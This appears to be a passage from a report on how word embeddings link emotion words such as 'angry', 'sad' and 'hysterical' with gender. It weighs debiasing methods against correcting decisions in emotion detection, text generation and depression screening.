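| Threat | Women's pay relative to men's | US regions | 51% | women's relative pay is lower |

Lists of random words never explained more than 9%, so chance is unlikely to explain the strongest results. The figures may still be too high. The researchers tested many combinations of lists and statistics, and only three of the nine themes they present for countries also appear among the nine for US regions. If they tried other themes and presented the most successful, the strongest results would partly reflect that choice. The figures also depend on the embedding method. In a version of the threat test that chose its words using all the regions, word2vec explained 61% of the variation in pay, fastText 38% and GloVe 30%.

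The threat list is the closest to emotion, since it includes "scary", "frightening" and "horrifying". But these words describe what causes fear, and the statistic is about pay, so the result doesn't show whether women in Utah are more often afraid. Women earned 69.9 cents for each dollar men earned in Utah and 91.2 cents in Vermont, but the two states also differ in many other ways that could affect how people tweet.

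A comparison of individual adjectives suggests that the associations may be more informative about status. Adjectives that leaned more feminine in places with a smaller pay gap were, on average, more pleasant and more dominant than those that leaned more feminine in places with a larger one. The same pattern held for women's share of the workforce, of state legislators and of mathematics and computing degrees. People seem to tweet about women in more pleasant and more dominant words where women have more money and power. If anger leans masculine partly because it is a dominant emotion, that lean could reflect men's greater power even if men are no angrier than women.

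A perfect correlation across places would still not show that an association leans toward the correct gender. If an error made every score more masculine by the same amount, the regions would keep their order and the correlation would not change, but words with a slight feminine lean could look masculine. English-language tweets from a country where few people speak English also come from an unusual group, and only 98,000 of the tweets came from Mauritius. A comparable test for emotion words would need reports from women and men in dozens of countries of the anger, fear, joy and sadness they feel at the moment, and embeddings trained on what people in those countries write in their own languages.

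## Should debiasing remove the link between emotion and gender?

Whether to remove the link depends on what people will do with the vectors. Historians who study stereotypes need it as evidence. Developers of programs that write about people or assess them have good reason to prevent stereotyped results, but they will probably do better by changing the training examples or checking the output than by changing the vectors. Most of the debate concerns occupation words, so its arguments need some adjustment before they apply to emotion words such as "furious" or "sad".

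### The case for removal

Kirtane and Anand want to "de-correlate gender with occupation and emotions" in Hindi and Marathi. They treat every emotion word as neutral, so they count any difference between its similarity to masculine words and its similarity to feminine words as bias. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, Schmidt had earlier proposed taking gender out of an embedding entirely by removing one dimension for each pair of gendered words. That would also remove much of the difference between "king" and "queen", which isn't necessary to debias "angry".

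Kirtane and Anand argue that stereotypes undermine the people they describe, and that programs built on the vectors learn those stereotypes. They give "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse" as examples, but don't say what harm follows when an embedding links women with sadness.

Their paper and the Chinese study by Li and colleagues both appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' *4th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2022). The workshop's reviewers assessed each paper's "bias statement" as well as its technical content. Such statements meet the demand Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues made in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) that researchers who call something biased should explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way and to whom.

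Blodgett and her co-authors also distinguish two kinds of harm, which *Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) summarises. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds something, such as jobs or medical care, from a group. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes a group or leaves it out, even if no particular person loses anything. Emotion words could be involved in both. A screening program that overlooks depressed men withholds help from them, and a story generator that always makes women weep and men shout spreads a stereotype.

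Li and colleagues come closer to explaining the harm for emotions. They worry about people who don't fit the usual expectations, because once a system relies on the stereotype, "the uniqueness between person and person is erased". They see harm to both sexes. Linking men with anger and women with passive emotions could lead a text generator to put women in a subordinate position, while the image of the rational man suppresses men's emotional needs. They regard even the flattering link between women and pleasant words as a form of benevolent sexism, because it comes with an expectation that women will always be gentle.

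But they don't propose debiasing. Ideally, they think, a system would not emphasise certain characteristics of a person because of that person's gender, and a developer could try to achieve this without changing the vectors. The vector for "sad" doesn't describe any particular person, so it can erase someone's individuality only when a program uses it to guess what that person feels.

Suppose, for example, that a program must decide whether people who "slammed the door and sat in the dark" were angry or sad, and that 55% of the men and 45% of the women were angry. A program that ignores gender and guesses at random is right half the time. A program that uses gender answers "angry" for every man and "sad" for every woman, and is right 55% of the time. But it is wrong about every sad man and every angry woman, while the random program is wrong about only half of them.

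In this example the association is accurate, but using it still puts all the errors on the people who don't match it. A developer might accept that for some purposes. The five extra points of accuracy don't settle whether it is fair, so showing that an association is accurate isn't enough to show that a program may act on it. The case that real emotion associations are accurate is also weak, since women and men differ little in what they report feeling from moment to moment. How often people write about something is a poor guide to how common it is. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that people mention heads more often than kidneys, although kidneys are no rarer.

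Debiasing may also fail to remove the link between emotion and gender. Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. A score of zero after projection therefore shows only that one measure no longer detects the association. Gonen and Goldberg are less concerned about a word's closeness to "he" or "she" than about classifiers that infer gender from its other neighbours. Debiasing could do harm if a developer takes the zero as proof of fairness and skips testing the finished program.

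### Sorting words before debiasing

Some gender associations are useful. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, give the example of a shopping recommendation system, which works better if it associates "beard" with men and "bikini" with women. They therefore sort words into four classes (feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical) and try to remove gender associations only where they are unfair.

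Their method uses an autoencoder, a pair of small neural networks. The first network, E, turns each word vector w into a new vector. The second, D, tries to rebuild the original from the new one. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r.

The four parts work as follows:

- L_f relies on another network, which scores how feminine each new vector is, from 0 to 1. The penalty grows when a word on the feminine list scores below 1 or any other word scores above 0.
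- L_m does the same for masculine words.
- L_g adds up (v · E(w))² over the neutral and stereotypical words, where v is the average difference between the masculine and feminine words in a set of pairs. It is zero when these words have no component along that direction.
- L_r adds up ‖D(E(w)) − w‖² over all the words, so it penalises any loss of the original information.

The λs determine how much each part counts. Kaneko and Bollegala chose 1 for λ_r and 0.0001 for each of the others, because higher values for the gender terms damaged the vectors.

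They tested the result on 440 questions. Each question offers four pairs of words, and the program picks the pair whose difference is closest to that between "he" and "she". The right answer is a pair that differs in gender by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress". One wrong answer is a gender stereotype, such as "doctor" and "nurse", and the other two are unrelated to gender.

| Embedding | Chose the pair that differs by definition | Chose the stereotype | Chose an unrelated pair |
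|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| GloVe debiased by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 84.1% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| GloVe through the autoencoder, without the gender terms | 82.7% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| GloVe through the full method | 84.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

The full method gives the fewest stereotyped answers, but most of the improvement doesn't come from sorting words. Passing the vectors through an autoencoder with no gender terms already lowers the share of stereotyped answers from 10.9% to 8.2%. Adding the gender terms lowers that share only to 8.0%, but also raises the share of right answers from 82.7% to 84.3%. The method barely lowers accuracy on a large set of analogies, from 70.3% to 69.9%.

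Emotion words are hard to fit into the four classes. Kaneko and Bollegala's stereotypical list consists of 166 occupations. Two annotators chose the 1,031 words on the neutral list from the 3,000 most frequent in English, so any emotion words on the lists are probably on the neutral one.

"Sad" could be classed as neutral, by its dictionary definition, or as stereotypical, by what people believe. The choice makes no difference in this method, because L_g pushes both classes toward zero in the same way. The method would protect the feminine lean of "sad" only if someone put the word on the feminine list with "queen" and "daughter", where it clearly doesn't belong. The same goes for "furious" and the masculine list. The first network also changes words that are on none of the lists, based on what it learned from the listed words.

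It is harder to decide whether debiasing should change "hysterical". The word comes from the Greek for "womb", and doctors long used "hysteria" as a diagnosis for women. As an insult it draws on a stereotype of women, but it is close to gender-neutral when it means "very funny". Removing the feminine association would make a program meant to detect sexist abuse classify the insult as harmless. Keeping it could lead a text generator to choose "hysterical" for an angry woman and "furious" for an angry man.

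The right class for a word may also change over time. In American texts, Garg and colleagues found "hysterical" among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920, but outside the top 100 by 1990. "Emotional" moved the other way and was in the top ten by 1990. A list of stereotypical words made in 1920 would therefore have been out of date by 1990.

*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) recommends leaving such decisions to a person, because automatic methods tend to remove too much. A person can see that "she" should stay close to "mother" but need not be close to "teacher". Few people would dispute the first judgement, but reasonable people could disagree about "tender" or "tearful", and the vectors would reflect the opinion of whoever chose which words to debias. Bryson (2016) raised this objection soon after the first debiasing papers. Academics,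 editors and bodies such as the Académie française have long tried to steer how people use words, and Bryson asked whether technology companies should now set the norms too.

*Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) instead separates factual gender, such as the information in "his" that a particular nurse is a man, from the general tendency to expect nurses to be women. It tries to remove that tendency from a language model while keeping the factual information. This suits emotions well because nobody has to decide whether "furious" is a masculine word. Given "She was furious", a program should keep the information that the person is a woman, but "furious" should not lead it to predict a man.

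The idea can't be applied directly to a static embedding, which gives "furious" the same vector regardless of who is furious. This also weakens the objection that debiasing destroys factual information about gender, because an English emotion adjective doesn't indicate anyone's sex. Removing the gender association could destroy such information in Spanish, where *furiosa* describes a woman and *furioso* a man.

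A developer could also limit debiasing to one group of words. *OSCaR* (2020) argues that debiasing need not apply to every group, and that people should be able to tailor it to a task. A developer could then remove the link between gender and emotion from an embedding used in an emotion classifier, but keep it in one used by a historian.

### Correcting the decision

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan use "bias" in a neutral sense, for the prior information that intelligent action requires. One such bias is that flowers are more pleasant than insects. They call a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and they reserve "prejudiced" for actions based on a stereotyped bias. By these definitions, an embedding in which "sad" is closer to feminine words than to masculine ones may contain a stereotype, but "prejudiced" applies only if a program treats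 someone differently because of it.

The three researchers prefer awareness of stereotypes to blindness to them. Debiasing changes what a system has learned about the world but doesn't determine how it will act, and prejudice can return through other words. People can know a stereotype and decide not to judge anyone by it, and the researchers want something similar for machines. They recommend stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable, for example by setting mathematical limits on how differently a program may treat two groups, or by adding a separate component that applies rules of conduct.

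Whether to remove a gender association depends partly on what the embeddings are used for. In their data, the gender association of an occupation's name correlated at 0.90, across 50 occupations, with the share of its workers in the United States who were women in 2015. This information would help a program that reads old job advertisements to estimate who did which job. A program that screens job applicants should not use it, even though it is just as accurate there, because the share of nurses who are women is no evidence about whether a particular man would be a good nurse.

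Bryson also objects that debiasing could make AI a source of "injected subliminal cultural change", whereas the 2017 team wanted to give people measurements so that they could change their culture deliberately. If readers meet thousands of texts in which men and women are equally sad and angry, their expectations may change without anyone having asked them. Bryson grants that the change might be for the better. The objection is weaker for emotion words than it seems, because unchanged vectors also influence readers, towards the old stereotype.

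Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) defend a related view in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, that a fair model sometimes has to recognise differences between groups. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a language model that treats the sexes identically will answer a question about it wrongly. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make a model worse at recognising when a difference between groups matters. They also distinguish questions of fact from questions of value and from mere associations. Whether people expect men to be angrier than women is a question of fact, and a model should answer yes, but it needs evidence about a user's brother to say whether he is angry.

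Correcting decisions at the point of use depends on each developer doing it, and many people who download free embeddings will never test their programs for fairness. Kaneko and Bollegala want to debias vectors before they reach programs that affect people, so that one correction serves everyone. That would be a good argument if debiased vectors reliably made programs fairer, but earlier studies found that an embedding's bias score often fails to predict the bias of a program that uses it, and depression classifiers trained without gendered pronouns became less fair. Developers therefore have to test their programs anyway, and can correct any bias they find at that stage.

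### Giving some documents less weight

*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) borrows historians' practice of considering who wrote a document, and why, before relying on it. The method keeps every document but gives some of them less weight, with the aim of producing an embedding that "understands its own bias".

McGovern first trains GloVe in the usual way and calculates a WEAT effect size. The next step is to estimate how much each document contributes to that effect size. Retraining the embedding without each document in turn would take far too long, so McGovern uses an approximation by Brunet and colleagues. It gives each document k a number β_k, which is positive if the document raises the effect size and negative if it lowers it. McGovern then adjusts the counts of which words occur near each other:

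X′ = X − β_k X_k,

where X holds the counts for the whole collection and X_k those for the document. If "angry" occurs near "he" ten times in a document with a β of 0.2, those ten occurrences count as eight. With a β of −0.2 they count as twelve. Finally, McGovern recalculates the vectors of the words in the WEAT lists and leaves all the others alone.

In a test on 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, the method reduced the effect size for the association of men with science and women with the arts by 20%, from 0.577 to 0.461. It also reduced a harmless association by 7%, that of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones. The embedding still solved about 35% of analogies. These are small changes in a small embedding, and McGovern presents them as a proof of concept. A user would also have to repeat the procedure for every set of words, so anger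 and sadness would each need their own lists.

The method would treat some writing about emotion unfairly. A document gets a high β because of which words appear near each other in it, regardless of its author's views. An essay criticising the phrase "female hysteria" could lose as much weight as a novel that uses it approvingly. The finished table also doesn't show which documents lost weight, so its users can't practise source criticism themselves. Training separate, labelled embeddings on novels, newspapers and encyclopedias would be closer to what historians do. Users could then see whether "angry" has a masculine association in one kind of text and a feminine one in another.

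### Does one score capture the harm?

Calado's criticism applies to both sides, because both rely on the same measurements. It draws on Queer Studies, a field that examines how paired categories such as male and female organise power. Calado argues that research on word vectors wrongly treats bias as something present or absent, or present to some degree, and wrongly equates fairness with symmetry between the genders.

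Calado challenges the first assumption by distinguishing stereotyping from denigration, which includes slurs, and from underrepresentation, which is a lack of information about a group. WEAT reduces all three to one number, whose size doesn't measure how harmful an association is. "Delicate" leans feminine, but it can mean pleasant, subtle, sensitive, weak or ill. In Calado's view, none of these associations is harmful in itself, but harm arises when someone infers that women need protection or control. By contrast, "spinster" is an insult, unlike "bachelor".

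Emotion words vary in the same way. If "tearful" and "hysterical" had the same feminine score, a debiasing program would treat them the same, although only "hysterical" is used to dismiss what a woman says. Calling an association a stereotype therefore doesn't show that it does harm in every use.

This argument is limited because representational harm can lie in a whole pattern, which examining one association or sentence at a time may miss. A single story in which a woman cries at a funeral harms nobody, but if a program writes a million stories and only the women cry, readers may learn something false about men.

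The tests are also built on the assumption of symmetry. To remove gender bias from word-similarity tests in which people had rated "baby" and "mother", Kaneko and Bollegala added "baby" and "father" with the same rating, though no one had judged that pair. Similarly, placing "hysterical" at equal distances from "man" and "woman" would not mean that people use it equally against men and women. A scale from "he" to "she" also leaves out people who are neither, whom Li and colleagues mention among those harmed by stereotypes.

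Calado suggests adding to the training text instead of removing from it, and points to experiments that train models on phrases such as "the pretty doctor", which mix the stereotypes of two genders. For emotions, a developer could add sentences about tearful colonels and furious bridesmaids. In a static embedding this would also be a form of debiasing, since enough sentences about tearful colonels would move "tearful" toward "he". An advantage of this method is that people can read the added sentences and argue about them.

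### Measuring culture

Debiasing serves no purpose in research on stereotypes, because it removes the associations being studied. Surveys can't reach people who died decades ago, and living people may not admit to unpopular beliefs, but researchers can still study old texts. Garg and colleagues compared the gender scores of 230 adjectives in American texts with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people had rated the same words. The scores and ratings agreed more than chance would explain, but the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in at least one of the two comparisons. Patterns across many words are therefore more trustworthy than the score of a single word. The gender associations of adjectives as a whole changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other neighbouring decades.

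*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* describes embeddings for each year from 1900 to 1998. Words for work and politics were becoming less associated with women before 1945 and became more associated with them afterwards, following reforms under the American-led occupation. Words for the home showed no significant change. The gender scores of 18 occupations had a real but weak correlation (0.364) with women's share of the workers. The same method could show whether the word "anger" has become less masculine over a century, and whether its association changed along with women's position at work.

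Researchers measuring a stereotype need to correct errors, such as those caused by word frequency or grammatical gender. These corrections make the measurement more accurate, whereas debiasing would remove the stereotype itself.

### Detecting emotion

A program doesn't need to know anyone's sex to find anger in "She was furious". In clear sentences like this, the link between anger and men can't help and might do harm. The link affects the answer most when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when someone slams a door, and it makes the program worse for people who don't fit the stereotype.

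Removing the link by projection would probably destroy little emotional information, but the gain is also likely to be small. Changing only the gender in a sentence barely moved most systems' scores, and programs without word vectors also make more errors on men's posts. Developers would learn more by comparing error rates for women and men on texts whose writers have named their own emotions. If they find a gap, they can try training on extra examples with the genders swapped. They should keep the feminine association of "hysterical" if the program also has to recognise insults.

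### Generating text about people

Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she". To translate *O kızgın* ("he or she is angry") into English, a program has to add a gender that the original lacks. If it always chooses "he" for anger and "she" for sadness, it adds a stereotype that the writer didn't express. Removing the link would make the choice less predictable, but it would still be a guess. Google's translation system has a better solution, which Kaneko and Bollegala mention. It offers a masculine and a feminine version when the gender is unclear, which corrects the output without changing the vectors.

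Story writing is more difficult because there is no original to check against. A model without the link might write fewer weeping women and shouting men when nobody has asked for them. It might also be worse at imitating a Victorian novel, writing a character who tells women to smile, or explaining the stereotype to a student. A developer can instead keep the model's knowledge of the link and count how often it gives each emotion to women and to men across thousands of stories. Debiasing word2vec or GloVe would not change chatbots' stories, because chatbots don't use static embeddings.

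### Screening for depression

Errors matter most in screening for depression, because a missed case can leave someone without treatment. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, which might seem a reason to let a program take gender into account. Suppose that 10% of women and 5% of men in a clinic have depression, and that a patient's notes contain symptoms nine times as common in depressed patients as in others. The probability of depression is then 50% for a woman and 32% for a man with the same notes. If the clinic contacts everyone above 40%, it will contact the woman but not the man.

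This is the best estimate if the 5% is right. But if doctors overlook depression in men, the true rate is higher, and the program will repeat their mistake. A clinic that wants to use such rates can enter the patient's sex as a separate input, so that doctors can see its effect and switch it off.

Word vectors are a bad way to supply this information. Depression words lean feminine in some embeddings and masculine in others, so the same patient could get a different result depending on which embedding the developer downloaded. Removing the lean would therefore lose nothing of clinical value, so the case for removal is stronger here than in the other three uses. Even so, adding gender-swapped copies of the training notes is the better-supported first step. The clinic should then compare how many cases the program misses among real women and men, because swapping pronouns can't show whether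 women and men describe their symptoms differently.
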